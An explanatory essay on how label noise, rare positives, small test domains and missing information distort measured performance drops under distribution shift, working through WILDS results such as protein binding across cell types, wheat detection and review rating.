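ImageNet-V2 is a new ImageNet test set matched to the original on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that an image shows its labelled class. Models were 11 to 14 points less accurate on it than on the original.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to noise in the matching. A selection frequency measured with only a few workers is sometimes too high by chance. If the pool of new photographs contains more poor ones than the original pool did, new photographs with a given measured frequency will be worse on average than original photographs with the same measured frequency. After they remeasured the frequencies and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

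Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, point to a different cause. Many photographs show several objects, but the benchmark accepts only one label for each photograph. When they gave 315 models as many guesses per image as it has valid labels, the gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 shrank substantially. In an earlier hand-checked sample that they cite, 30.0 percent of ImageNet images and 34.4 percent of ImageNet-V2 images had several valid labels. The extra multi-object images could therefore account for at most 4.4 points of the drop, and only if models failed on every one of them. The explanation could cover more only if images with several objects were also harder in ImageNet-V2 than in ImageNet.

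### Noisy measurements

In some tasks the label is a number, and researchers score a model by the correlation *r* between its predictions and the measured values. If each measured value is the true value *y* plus an independent error ε, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{var}(y)}{\operatorname{var}(y) + \operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}}$$

The fraction under the root is the reliability of the measurements. With a true correlation of 0.80, a reliability of 0.9 gives an observed correlation of 0.76, and a reliability of 0.6 gives 0.62. Because reliability depends on the variance of the true values, the same measurement error lowers the observed correlation more in a domain where those values vary less.

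The poverty dataset in WILDS may show both effects. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict household wealth from satellite images of African settlements. On held-out data from the training countries, the correlation between predicted and measured wealth was 0.82 across all settlements, but 0.66 among urban ones and 0.57 among rural ones. Wealth varies less within either group than between them.

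Rural data are also noisier because the survey programme moves the recorded locations at random to protect privacy, by up to 2 kilometres in towns and up to 10 kilometres in the countryside. Each image covers about 6.7 kilometres on a side, so an urban settlement always stays within its image, but a rural one can fall outside. The resulting mismatch between image and wealth figure weakens the correlation much as a bad measurement would. Noise may not be the only cause of the lower rural score, since the model also uses night-time lights, which Koh and colleagues note are uniformly faint in rural areas.

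### Missing information

Labels can be perfectly correct and still be unpredictable from the inputs. In a two-class task, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that an example with input *x* is positive. The best possible guess is the more likely class, so no model can have an accuracy above

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p(x),\, 1-p(x))\big]$$

If the most likely label for every input has a 95 percent chance of being correct in one domain and a 75 percent chance in another, the noise ceilings on accuracy are 95 and 75 percent. More training data cannot raise these ceilings, but more informative inputs can.

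Koh and colleagues found a likely example in records of police stops in New York from 2009 to 2012. In each of the 506,283 stops, an officer suspected the pedestrian of carrying an illegal weapon, and in 3.5 percent the officer found one. They trained a model to predict these cases from what officers could observe beforehand. They set it to find 60 percent of the weapons and measured its precision, the share of flagged pedestrians who had a weapon. Precision was 0.362 for white pedestrians and 0.135 for Black pedestrians. Among boroughs, it was lowest in the Bronx, at 0.075.

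Training only on the groups where the model did poorly did not improve its precision on them. Koh and colleagues tried this with training sets of equal size, and precision went from 0.135 to 0.131 for Black pedestrians and from 0.075 to 0.074 for the Bronx. If the model had done poorly because it had learned patterns specific to other groups, this training should have helped. Koh and colleagues concluded that predictions for some groups are intrinsically noisier, and that better predictions might require additional features.

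The Bronx result is the stronger evidence because the Bronx supplied only 29 percent of the stops available for training. Black pedestrians made up 64 percent, so a model trained on everyone had already learned mostly from them, and a specialised model had little room to differ from it. Missing information may not be the whole explanation for either result, because precision also falls when weapons are rarer among the people stopped.

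### Rare positives

Let *p* be the share of positives in a domain, *r* the share of them that a model finds, and *f* the share of negatives that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

A model that finds 60 percent of the positives and raises false alarms on 0.2 percent of the negatives has a precision of about 64 percent in a domain with 0.6 percent positives, but about 38 percent in one with 0.2 percent. The model separates positives from negatives equally well in both domains, but the second has fewer true positives relative to false alarms. Average precision (AP) averages precision over many thresholds, so it also depends on how rare positives are.

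Differences this large do occur. In a WILDS experiment on where proteins bind to DNA, the share of positives ranged from about 0.2 to 0.65 percent depending on the type of cell. A train-to-train gap in AP between such domains partly reflects how rare positives are, whereas a test-to-test gap keeps rarity fixed because it uses one test set. Researchers can also recompute precision for a common share of positives, since *r* and *f* do not depend on *p*. With 0.4 percent positives, the example model has a precision of 55 percent whichever domain it is tested on. AUC, the measure used in the chest X-ray study, does not depend on rarity.

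Labelling errors also distort recall more when positives are rare. Suppose annotators wrongly mark one negative in a thousand as positive. In a domain with 0.2 percent true positives, a third of the labelled positives would be wrong, and a perfect model would find only two thirds of them. With 0.6 percent true positives, it would find 86 percent. The model's accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points in either domain.

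### Small domains

A score from a few examples varies by chance. If a model's true accuracy on a domain is α and the test has *n* examples, the standard deviation of the observed accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

When a benchmark reports the worst domains, a domain can be among them through bad luck. In one WILDS task, a model predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Each reviewer is a domain, and the test set has 75 reviews from each. The model's average accuracy is 71.9 percent, but its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile is only 53.8 percent. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4 percent.

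One might conclude that chance accounts for 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap. That overstates its role, because independent sources of variation add up as variances:

$$\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{real}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{chance}}^2$$

If reviewers' scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, which makes the observed standard deviation about 14 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 5 points, and real differences between reviewers alone about 13. Without chance, the 10th percentile would be around 55 percent, so most of the gap between the mean and the 10th percentile comes from these differences.

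Chance accounts for more of the gap between the average and the 10th percentile when each reviewer has fewer test reviews. In a similar experiment on Yelp reviews, Koh and colleagues had 25 test reviews per reviewer. Average accuracy was 71.5 percent and the 10th percentile was 56.0 percent. Chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 60.1 percent if the model were equally accurate for every reviewer. Removing the effect of chance by the same calculation as before raises the observed 10th percentile to about 61 percent. This reduces the Yelp gap from 15.5 points to about 10, while the gap in the earlier experiment only falls from 18.1 points to about 17.

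A real difference in a model's accuracy between reviewers is not necessarily caused by the shift. Some people may write reviews that reveal little about the rating they give, which is another case of missing information. As with the toxic comments, Koh and colleagues had too little data from each group to check this.

### Wrong labels in the training data

The quality of training labels affects how much a model can learn from a domain. In a two-class task where the link between input and label is weak, randomly flipping a fraction *e* of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2*e*, and a model needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many examples to compensate. That is 1.7 times as many at an error rate of 12 percent and more than 6 times as many at 30 percent. Two training sets of the same size can therefore differ greatly in training value.

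Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, trained a classifier on handwritten digits rotated by different angles, with each angle as a domain, and swapped 30 percent of the labels between easily confused digits. They then compared two methods of repairing the labels. With the weaker method, 75.7 percent of the labels were correct and accuracy on an unseen domain was 87.9 percent. With the better method, 98.1 percent of the labels were correct and accuracy on the unseen domain was 97.8 percent. Accuracy on the training domains also rose by about 10 points, so the better method greatly improved the model but barely changed the train-to-train gap.

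The test-to-test gap is more vulnerable because noisy labels in the test domain can turn it negative, as in super-transfer. If the shift lowers the score by 6 points and noise makes the test domain's data worth 10 points less for training than the training domains' data, the gap is 6 − 10 = −4. This problem may arise whenever the test domain has the poorer data, as liver tissue does in the WILDS protein-binding experiment.

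Systematic labelling mistakes push the gap the other way. Suppose 12 percent of a test domain's labels are wrong, and the reference model has learned to repeat 95 percent of those mistakes. The OOD model trained on clean labels from another domain, and both models are 90 percent accurate on the correctly labelled examples. On the original labels, the reference model scores 90.6 percent and the OOD model 80.4 percent, a test-to-test gap of about 10 points. On corrected labels, the reference model would score 79.8 percent and the OOD model 90 percent, so the OOD model is about 10 points better.

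Methods for finding wrong labels do not easily solve this, because an unfamiliar domain can look like noise. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model's loss is 0.67 on a correctly labelled dog in an unusual style and 0.65 on a mislabelled image. They found that methods designed for noisy labels tend to favour the domains that are easiest to learn, and that methods designed for domain generalization lose most of their benefit when labels are noisy. Experiments may also leave out the case that matters most for comparing domains, where noise differs among the training domains or among the test domains. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), for example, uses the same probability of a wrong label for all training domains and assumes that the test labels are clean.

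### When noise breaks the link between ID and OOD accuracy

Models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy across many datasets, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training labels can reverse this pattern. They trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite images, after flipping labels with a probability of 0.5 and making the region of the world a misleading clue to the label. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The relationship was positive without the label noise, and it stayed positive but weaker when models did not completely fit the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

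Sanyal and colleagues argue that the features relevant to the task cannot account for a wrong label, so a model that fits the label has to give weight to irrelevant features, which they call nuisance features. These do little harm while the data distribution stays the same, but a shift can change many of them at once.

They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses *k* nuisance features with weights between τ and *M* in size, and a shift pushes against those weights by at least γ on average, with random variation σ in each feature. If *C* is the largest margin by which the classifier gets positive examples right, and is at most τγ*k*, the shift makes it misclassify any one of them with probability at least

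$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

With τ = *M* = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and *C* = 5, the guaranteed error is 46 percent for 20 nuisance features and 94 percent for 40. The error rises because the features' pushes add up faster than their random variations.

In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier used more nuisance features to fit the additional wrong labels. The conditions were severe, with half the satellite labels at risk of corruption and a misleading feature built in. In a similar experiment on coloured digits, the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy reversed only at the higher noise levels. Where it reverses, selecting the model with the best ID score gives a worse model for the new domain. The additive model also fails there, because noisy training labels increase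 the accuracy lost to the shift as well as lowering training value.

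## What did the two comparisons show for protein binding across cell types?

Koh and colleagues ran both comparisons on a dataset they considered for WILDS but left out. The task is to predict where a protein binds to DNA, and each cell type is a domain.

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to specific DNA sequences and switch genes on or off. Biologists locate their binding sites with an experiment called ChIP-seq, which they have to repeat for every protein in every cell type. Humans have about 1,600 transcription factors, so researchers would like to predict the sites instead. The DNA sequence alone is not enough, because it is the same in every cell type while the binding sites differ. Binding also depends on whether the DNA at a site is accessible, which a cheaper experiment called DNase-seq measures across the whole genome. Koh and colleagues trained neural networks to predict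 binding from both sequence and accessibility. Accessibility is the only input that changes between cell types.

The data come from a DREAM Challenges contest to find the best model for predicting protein binding across cell types. Koh and colleagues used the data for two proteins, MAX with eight cell types and JUND with six.

### How the experiment worked

The model takes a window of 12,800 DNA letters and predicts whether the protein binds in each of 128 overlapping 200-letter bins in the middle. Fewer than 1 percent of bins contain a binding site, so the metric is average precision (AP).

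For each split, one cell type is the test domain, another is the validation domain, and the rest are training domains. Koh and colleagues used the validation domain to choose the training settings and to decide when to stop training. They also took test data only from chromosomes 1, 8 and 21, validation data only from chromosomes 2, 9 and 11, and training data from the others. Without this separation, a model could memorise a binding site in one cell type and recall it in another.

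The train-to-train reference is the pooled model's score on the test chromosomes of its own training cell types. For the test-to-test reference, Koh and colleagues trained a local model on the training chromosomes of the test cell type and evaluated it on the same test set as the pooled model. They trained every model ten times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

The local model learns from one cell type, while the pooled model learns from six for MAX and four for JUND. Before filtering, the local model therefore has a sixth as many training windows for MAX and a quarter as many for JUND, which probably makes the test-to-test gaps too small.

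The original split follows the contest and tests only on liver, the one primary tissue in the data, taken from a human donor. The other cell types are cell lines that have grown in laboratories for many generations. The split is realistic because data is easier to collect from cell lines than from tissues. The round-robin evaluation instead uses each cell type in turn as the test domain.

| Protein and evaluation | Train-to-train reference | OOD score | Test-to-test reference | Train-to-train gap | Test-to-test gap |
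|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX, original split (liver) | 68.3 | 45.0 | 57.6 | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| JUND, original split (liver) | 66.7 | 42.3 | 56.0 | 24.4 | 13.7 |
| MAX, round-robin average | 64.9 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| JUND, round-robin average | 54.1 | 42.9 | 62.4 | 11.2 | 19.5 |

On liver, the train-to-train gap is nearly twice the test-to-test gap for both proteins. Even when trained on liver, a model scores about 11 points lower there than the pooled model does on the cell types it was trained on. Koh and colleagues attribute this difference to the liver data, which are noisier than the data from many of the cell lines.

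Such noise widens the train-to-train gap and narrows the test-to-test gap, so under the additive model the true performance drop caused by the shift would lie between the two, at roughly 13 to 24 points for each protein.

In the round-robin averages, the two gaps are almost equal for MAX, but the test-to-test gap is about 8 points larger for JUND.

### The gaps for each cell type

The near-agreement for MAX disappears when each cell type is considered separately. Each row in the table below is a round-robin split, and the last column gives the share of bins that contain a binding site.

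| Protein | Test cell type | Train-to-train gap | Test-to-test gap | Positive bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | liver | 29.9 | 19.1 | 0.49% |
| MAX | GM12878 | 22.9 | 2.9 | 0.19% |
| MAX | H1-hESC | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.44% |
| MAX | A549 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.59% |
| MAX | HeLa-S3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.42% |
| MAX | K562 | −4.4 | 12.3 | 0.65% |
| MAX | HCT116 | −4.5 | 5.1 | 0.65% |
| MAX | HepG2 | −6.3 | 0.0 | 0.62% |
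| JUND | liver | 36.1 | 26.8 | 0.45% |
| JUND | HepG2 | 31.8 | 41.6 | 0.35% |
| JUND | MCF-7 | 26.4 | 3.9 | 0.18% |
| JUND | HCT116 | −2.3 | 15.5 | 0.41% |
| JUND | HeLa-S3 | −6.6 | 4.3 | 0.36% |
| JUND | K562 | −17.9 | 24.8 | 0.39% |

Judged by the train-to-train gap alone, MAX models seem to transfer badly to GM12878 and well to K562. The test-to-test gap gives the opposite ranking. On GM12878, the pooled model scores 46.3 and a model trained there scores only 49.2. On K562, the pooled model scores 63.6, slightly more than on its own cell types, but a model trained on K562 scores 75.9.

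The train-to-train gap is negative in six of the 14 rows, and the test-to-test gap is never negative. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. For MAX on K562, the two scores used to compute the train-to-train gap of −4.4 each have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The GM12878 result is much more reliable, since none of its three scores has a standard deviation above 1.5.

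For JUND on K562, the train-to-train reference is unreliable. The pooled model scored only 54.2 on its own training data, with a standard deviation of 10.5 across seeds, whereas the pooled JUND models in the other splits scored between 75 and 84. It scored 33.3 on the test chromosomes of its own cell types. The gap of −17.9 therefore reflects failed training more than successful transfer. The failure probably also lowered the OOD score, which would inflate the test-to-test gap of 24.8. Koh and colleagues chose this model's settings by its performance on liver, the validation domain in that split. In another split, which used K562 as the validation domain and different training cell types, a pooled model scored 69.8 on K562. That score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected the model for its performance on K562, but it suggests that much of the 24.8-point gap is not an inevitable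 result of the shift.

The choice of validation domain, which also changes the training pool, matters for liver too, the test domain in both evaluations. The pooled JUND model scored 42.3 on liver when HepG2 was the validation domain, and 29.2 when MCF-7 was the validation domain and HepG2 replaced it in the training pool. The test-to-test gap rose from 13.7 to 26.8, although the test data and the local reference were the same.

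### Rare binding sites

The train-to-train gap exceeds the test-to-test gap by the most in GM12878 and MCF-7, which also have the fewest binding sites, at about 0.19 percent of bins. This rarity could explain much of the train-to-train gap.

The precision formula gives a rough estimate of how much the rarity of binding sites lowers the scores. The six cell types that the MAX model trained on before its GM12878 test average 0.57 percent positive bins. A detector with 69 percent precision on those cell types would have about 43 percent precision in GM12878 if it found the same share of binding sites and raised false alarms at the same rate. The actual scores are 69.2 and 46.3. For JUND in MCF-7, the same calculation lowers 53.6 to about 35, while the actual OOD score is 27.2. Rarity alone could account for the whole train-to-train gap in GM12878 and about two thirds of it in MCF-7. These figures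 are only indicative, because the conversion uses a single threshold and AP uses many.

Binding sites may be rare in GM12878 because MAX binds to fewer places in these cells or because the ChIP-seq experiment missed some sites, and the calculation does not show which. Missed sites would also lower the noise ceiling. Either way, the local model has few positive examples to learn from and may be a weak reference, so a test-to-test gap of 2.9 does not prove that the shift is harmless.

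Of the six JUND cell types, liver has the largest share of positive bins, yet its local model scores 56.0, lower than every other local model except the one for MCF-7. The rarity of positive bins therefore cannot explain the low scores on liver, and noise in the liver data is a more plausible explanation.

Koh and colleagues also report the share of each cell type's binding sites that are specific to it, meaning that the protein binds there in at most one other cell type. For MAX, the share is highest in liver (52 percent) and K562 (37 percent), which have the two largest test-to-test gaps. For JUND, it is highest in liver (52 percent), HepG2 (51 percent) and K562 (41 percent), which have the three largest gaps. This pattern is expected if the test-to-test gap measures differences in where the protein binds. The train-to-train gap for K562 is negative for both proteins. The evidence is limited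 because false binding sites in a noisy experiment would also look specific to one cell type.

### One model for several cell types

The two average gaps for JUND, 11.2 and 19.5, can differ even though every cell type takes a turn as the test domain, because the pooled models' training and ID test data mix several cell types. The pooled models average 54.1 on their ID tests, compared with 62.4 for the local models. Koh and colleagues infer that a pooled model cannot fit JUND binding in several cell types at once. MAX does not have this problem, since the pooled models score 64.9 and the local models 65.4.

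They suggest two explanations. The network may be too small, or its inputs may lack information needed to tell the cell types apart. JUND binds together with partner proteins, and if the available partners differ between two cell types, the same sequence and accessibility could lead to binding in one but not the other. A local model doesn't need information about the partners, because it is trained on a single cell type. A pooled model has to make one prediction for both cell types, like the shared spam filter for users who disagree about newsletters, and a larger network would not resolve that conflict.

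If pooling did not hurt performance, a pooled model should score about as well on its training cell types as the local models for those cell types do on average. The table below makes this comparison for each of the seven JUND splits.

| Test and validation cell types | HepG2 in the training pool? | Pooled model | Average of local models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liver, HepG2 (original split) | no | 66.7 | 61.6 | +5.1 |
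| HeLa-S3, HepG2 | no | 60.0 | 57.9 | +2.1 |
| HepG2, K562 | no | 62.3 | 56.6 | +5.7 |
| liver, MCF-7 | yes | 65.3 | 71.9 | −6.6 |
| HCT116, HeLa-S3 | yes | 50.6 | 58.8 | −8.2 |
| MCF-7, HCT116 | yes | 53.6 | 68.8 | −15.2 |
| K562, liver | yes | 33.3 | 60.6 | −27.3 |

Excluding the unstable K562 split cuts the average shortfall in the round-robin evaluation almost in half, from about 8 points to about 4. The rest comes mostly from the splits that train on HepG2, a liver cancer cell line. All four pooled models trained on HepG2 do worse than the local models, while all three trained without it do better.

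HepG2 also stands out as a test domain. Its local JUND model scores 72.1, so the inputs contain enough information to predict binding there, but a pooled model trained on other cell types scores only 30.5. This suggests that the relationship between the inputs and JUND binding is different in HepG2. For MAX, the pooled and local models both score 68.4 on HepG2, so the cell line is not unusual for every protein. The pattern suggests a conflict between HepG2 and the other cell types but does not prove one, because there are only seven splits and the AP of a pooled test set need not equal the average AP of its parts.

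Keilwagen, Posch and Grau (2019), in *Accurate prediction of cell type-specific transcription factor binding*, found further signs that JUND behaves differently from one cell type to another. Their method, which shared first place among 40 teams in the original contest, combines accessibility with motifs, the short DNA patterns that a protein prefers. For JUND, including motifs lowered the score on the new cell type by 8 points on the 0 to 100 scale, the only such decrease among their 13 tests. Repeated rounds of training on difficult negative examples also lowered JUND's score by about 4 points, although they improved every model trained and tested on a single cell type. Both results would make sense if the method learned binding patterns that were correct for the training cells but wrong for the test cells.

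Keilwagen and colleagues found that JUND and MAX models improved when trained on the test cell type, so the test-to-test gap on these proteins is also positive for a quite different kind of model.

### Why WILDS left the dataset out

The dataset appears in an appendix on shifts that do not cause performance drops, but on liver both comparisons show a drop of more than 12 points. Koh and colleagues excluded it because they doubted they could build a reliable benchmark from it.

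The original split had a single liver sample, which seemed too little evidence for general conclusions. Liver was also the only primary tissue, so the training cell lines might not contain what a model would need to learn to close the gap. For MAX, seeds that did better on HepG2, the validation domain, tended to do worse on liver. Selecting models by validation score would therefore tend to favor those that do worse on liver, and a method that did help on liver could look like a failure.

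The round-robin evaluation avoids depending on one tissue, but it had other problems. Koh and colleagues did not consider the average train-to-train gap for MAX (64.9 against 59.6) significant. The gap for JUND was larger, but they trusted it less because training was so unstable. They suspect that the instability is partly due to the rarity of binding sites, but did not test this. They also argued that training methods designed for robustness were unlikely to help with JUND, since the pooled model struggled even on its own training cell types.

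The conclusion about JUND depends on both comparisons. The train-to-train comparison alone would have shown a drop of 11 points, large enough to make JUND look like a useful test for such methods. Only the local models' scores revealed that the train-to-train reference was low.

### Later work on data quality

ChIP-seq produces short DNA fragments, called reads, which pile up in peaks where the protein binds. In *Modeling strategies for in vivo transcription factor binding predictions*, Aksu and Vingron (2026) assessed the quality of the contest's ChIP-seq data by measuring the fraction of reads that fall in peaks, since a low fraction usually means a weak signal. Across 36 combinations of protein and cell type, this fraction correlated with their best model's score (Spearman correlation 0.66). MAX in liver was one of four datasets on which a model trained on all proteins did better than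 models specialised to one protein. The fraction averaged 0.03 in those four datasets and 0.08 in the others.

This supports Koh and colleagues' explanation for the low MAX scores on liver, but not necessarily for JUND, which was not among the four. For GM12878 and MCF-7, low quality is also hard to distinguish from rare binding, because a protein that binds to few places can have a small fraction of reads in peaks even in a good experiment.

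Aksu and Vingron then estimated how much the labels limit any score. They ranked DNA regions by the strength of the ChIP-seq signal and checked how well this ranking reproduced the yes-or-no labels. With perfect data, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure much like AP, would be close to 1, but it ranged from 0.27 to 0.76. Their models scored about the same on two proteins, EGR1 (0.31) and ATF7 (0.34), but the EGR1 model reached 92 percent of the signal's score and the ATF7 model only 50 percent, so most of the room for improvement is in ATF7. A model can also exceed the signal's score, as one did for a protein in liver (0.47 versus 0.27).

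They recommend discarding datasets in which less than 2 percent of reads fall in peaks. This cutoff would not remove all the quality differences between domains, since the four weak datasets average 3 percent.

In *maxATAC*, Cazares, Rizvi and colleagues (2023) filtered their data more thoroughly before training, removing experiments with known critical problems, too few binding sites or, for some sources, poor agreement between repeated measurements. For 74 proteins, they held out each cell type in turn. A protein's median score on new cell types was nearly the same as its median score on a held-out chromosome of the training cell types, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two medians.

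Even with clean data, the shift between cell types may do more harm than this result suggests. It is a train-to-train comparison, and a median over all held-out cell types can hide large differences between them, just as the MAX average of 5.3 hides gaps from −6.3 to 29.9. Much of the correlation also comes from differences between proteins, whose median scores on new cell types ranged from 0.01 to 0.75.

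Results for single cell types are harder to interpret without a model trained on the same cell type. For the protein GATA3, Cazares and colleagues report a score of 0.43 on the A549 cell line and 0.51 to 0.56 on three others. They suggest that models trained on the other three learned a double motif that GATA3 does not bind in A549. That would be an effect of the shift, but GATA3 binding may also be harder to predict in A549 for any model, including one trained on A549.

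Cell types can also share so many binding sites that a model does well without learning how the cell types differ. *A pitfall for machine learning methods aiming to predict across cell types* (2020) therefore recommends a baseline that copies the experimental signal from the training cell types. This baseline does well when the cell types are similar. Cazares and colleagues included such a baseline, and their models beat it for 61 of the 74 proteins.

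Differences between domains can arise even after the experiment, when the data are processed. Schreiber, Boix and colleagues (2023), in *The ENCODE Imputation Challenge*, describe a contest to predict the results of other genomic experiments in new cell types. Signals in the test data were often much stronger than in the training data. The organisers traced this mainly to a software step that removes duplicate reads, which treated the older and newer types of sequencing data differently. They had first suspected that the newer experiments were of higher quality. Before they corrected for the difference, a baseline that averages the training cell types beat all but two of the 23 submitted models. Afterwards, more than half of the participants beat the baseline.

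A test-to-test comparison would not have exposed this error. A model trained on the newer experiments would have learned their stronger signals and scored well on them, and the resulting gap would have looked like a biological difference between cell types.

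## How often do the two comparisons disagree on other benchmarks?

On the protein-binding data, the train-to-train and test-to-test gaps differ by more than 5 points in 11 of the 14 round-robin tests. The domains are noisy and training is unstable, so this dataset may be an extreme case. Koh and colleagues also measured two gaps for wheat detection, land use and cell images, using a mixed-to-test model as the reference on the test domains.

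| Dataset and score | Train-to-train reference | Mixed-to-test reference | OOD score | Train-to-train gap | Mixed-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads, average accuracy | 77.1 | 63.3 | 51.2 (49.6 on half the images) | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| Land use, average accuracy | 59.7 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Land use, last year of the test data | 59.7 | 54.3 | 48.1 | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| Land use, worst region | 58.3 | 48.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 16.3 |
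| Cell images, average accuracy | 35.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 6.0 | 9.9 |

All the gaps are positive, so both comparisons show that the models lose accuracy, but they differ in how much. The train-to-train gap is 1.5 to 1.9 times the mixed-to-test gap for wheat and land use, but it is the smaller of the two for cell images.

### Wheat, satellite images and cells

For wheat, the gap fell from 25.9 to 13.7 points with the mixed-to-test model, which had seen half of each overseas session in training. This suggests that about half of the original drop reflects harder images or a weaker reference model. The table averages the session results by location to show where each explanation applies. Its train-to-train gap is the model's European score of 77.1 minus its score at that location.

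| Location | Sessions | Mixed-to-test reference | OOD score | Mixed-to-test gap | Train-to-train gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 | 78.3 | 77.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mexico | 3 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 11.8 | 20.6 |
| Queensland (UQ) | 11 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 10.6 | 26.5 |
| Kansas (KSU) | 4 | 72.2 | 50.9 | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| Arizona (Terraref) | 2 | 41.8 | 17.0 | 24.8 | 60.1 |

The detector's train-to-train gap is more than twice as large in Arizona as in Kansas. Compared with a reference model whose training data included images from the same fields, however, the detector loses about 25 points in Arizona and 21 in Kansas. The Arizona photographs have strong contrast, and leaves hide some of the wheat heads, so even the reference model scores below 50% on this measure, which penalises both missed heads and false detections. The Kansas photographs are easy for the reference model, so most of the gap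 there is probably due to the shift.

Queensland and Kansas have almost the same train-to-train gap, but the mixed-to-test gap is half as large in Queensland. Some of that difference may come from the reference, since three Queensland sessions each contributed fewer than ten training images. Scores for two of these sessions also vary by more than 10 points between training runs. Most of their images contain no wheat heads, and an empty image scores either 0 or 100 percent.

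The four Kansas sessions differ mainly in the wheat's growth stage, but the detector scored between 48.7 and 53.2 percent on all of them. Koh and colleagues conclude that growth stage is not a main cause of the drop. They could not identify which of the other differences between locations, such as wheat variety and sensor, matter most.

The land-use model assigns satellite images to 62 categories of building or land, and the shift is from older images to newer ones. The reference model's training set was half old and half newer images. Its accuracy on the old images was 59.0 percent, compared with 59.7 percent for the original model, so including newer images in training barely reduced accuracy on the old ones.

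The worst-region result is harder to interpret because the worst region changes. The model scored lowest in Africa on the later images, at 32.3 percent, but the same model scored lowest in Europe and Asia on the earlier images, at a little over 58 percent. The published gap of 26.0 points therefore compares Africa on the later images with other regions on the earlier ones. The model scored 69.1 percent in Africa on the earlier images, so the train-to-train gap for Africa alone is 36.8 points.

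The mixed-to-test reference scored 48.6 percent in its worst region, so it scored at least that in Africa, and the mixed-to-test gap there is at least 16.3 points. If Africa was also the reference's worst region, then even with recent images in its training data, it scored about 20 points lower there on recent images than the original model did on old ones. Part of the reason could be a change in what the African images show. Koh and colleagues found that the mix of categories in Africa differs greatly from that in other regions, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. They still attribute the drop largely to the shift in time and region, because a 16.3-point gap remains when the original model is compared with a reference trained on recent images.

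The cell images come from biological experiments that use small molecules to suppress genes. The model has to identify from a microscope image which of more than 1,100 treatments the cells received. Each experimental batch is a domain, since conditions vary slightly between batches. Here, the mixed-to-test reference is higher than the train-to-train one (39.8 percent against 35.9), so the train-to-train comparison understates the loss by about 4 points.

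Koh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mix of cell types. The model does worst on a type called U2OS, which makes up 3 of the 33 training batches (9 percent) and 1 of the 14 test batches (7 percent). This difference probably explains less than they suggest. Even if a model got every U2OS image wrong and every other image right, the difference in mix would change its average by only about 2 points. The 14 test batches may also be easier for other reasons.

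### Drops that the train-to-train gap hides

A model's performance can also seem not to drop when the model is tested on an easier domain. Koh and colleagues found an example in an experiment on Amazon reviews that they left out of the main benchmark. They trained a model to predict star ratings from reviews in four product categories (books, films and television, home and kitchen, and electronics) and tested it on categories it had not seen.

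The model scored 75.4 percent on held-out reviews from its own four categories and 75.2 percent on clothing, shoes and jewellery, a train-to-train gap of 0.2 points. A model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0 percent on them, so the test-to-test gap is 7.8 points. The train-to-train comparison hides this loss because clothing reviews are easier to rate than reviews in the original four categories.

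The same thing happened on a smaller scale with pet supplies. The original model scored 76.8 percent there, 1.4 points better than on its own categories, while a model trained on pet supplies scored 78.8. The original model did better on 18 of the 23 unseen categories than on the ones it had trained on. Koh and colleagues found only modest test-to-test gaps, or none, outside these two categories. They caution that this does not rule out larger drops, because some categories had far fewer reviews than the million used to train the original model, so the reference models trained on them are weaker.

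In tests of shifts over time, a model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 scored 75.0 percent on its training data and 76.0 percent on reviews from 2014 to 2018. A model trained on Yelp reviews up to 2013 scored 71.4 percent on its training data and 76.0 percent on later reviews. Since models rarely do better on held-out examples than on the ones they trained on, the train-to-train gaps are probably negative. The test-to-test gaps are positive, because models trained on the later reviews did slightly better still, by at most 1.1 points in any year for Amazon and about 3 points for Yelp. The two gaps therefore have opposite signs, but both comparisons support the conclusion that these models continue to perform well on later reviews.

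Only the test-to-test comparison is available for BDD100K, a collection of photographs taken from cars, because nobody trained the second model that a train-to-train comparison needs. Koh and colleagues had a model identify which of nine kinds of object, such as pedestrians, buses or traffic lights, appear in each photograph. About half of the training photographs were taken in daylight. The model scored 87.1 percent on a similar mixture and 89.7 percent on photographs taken outside daylight hours. In a separate test, a model trained on photographs from New York scored 87.9 percent there and 86.9 percent in California. Koh and colleagues concluded that neither shift caused a substantial drop.

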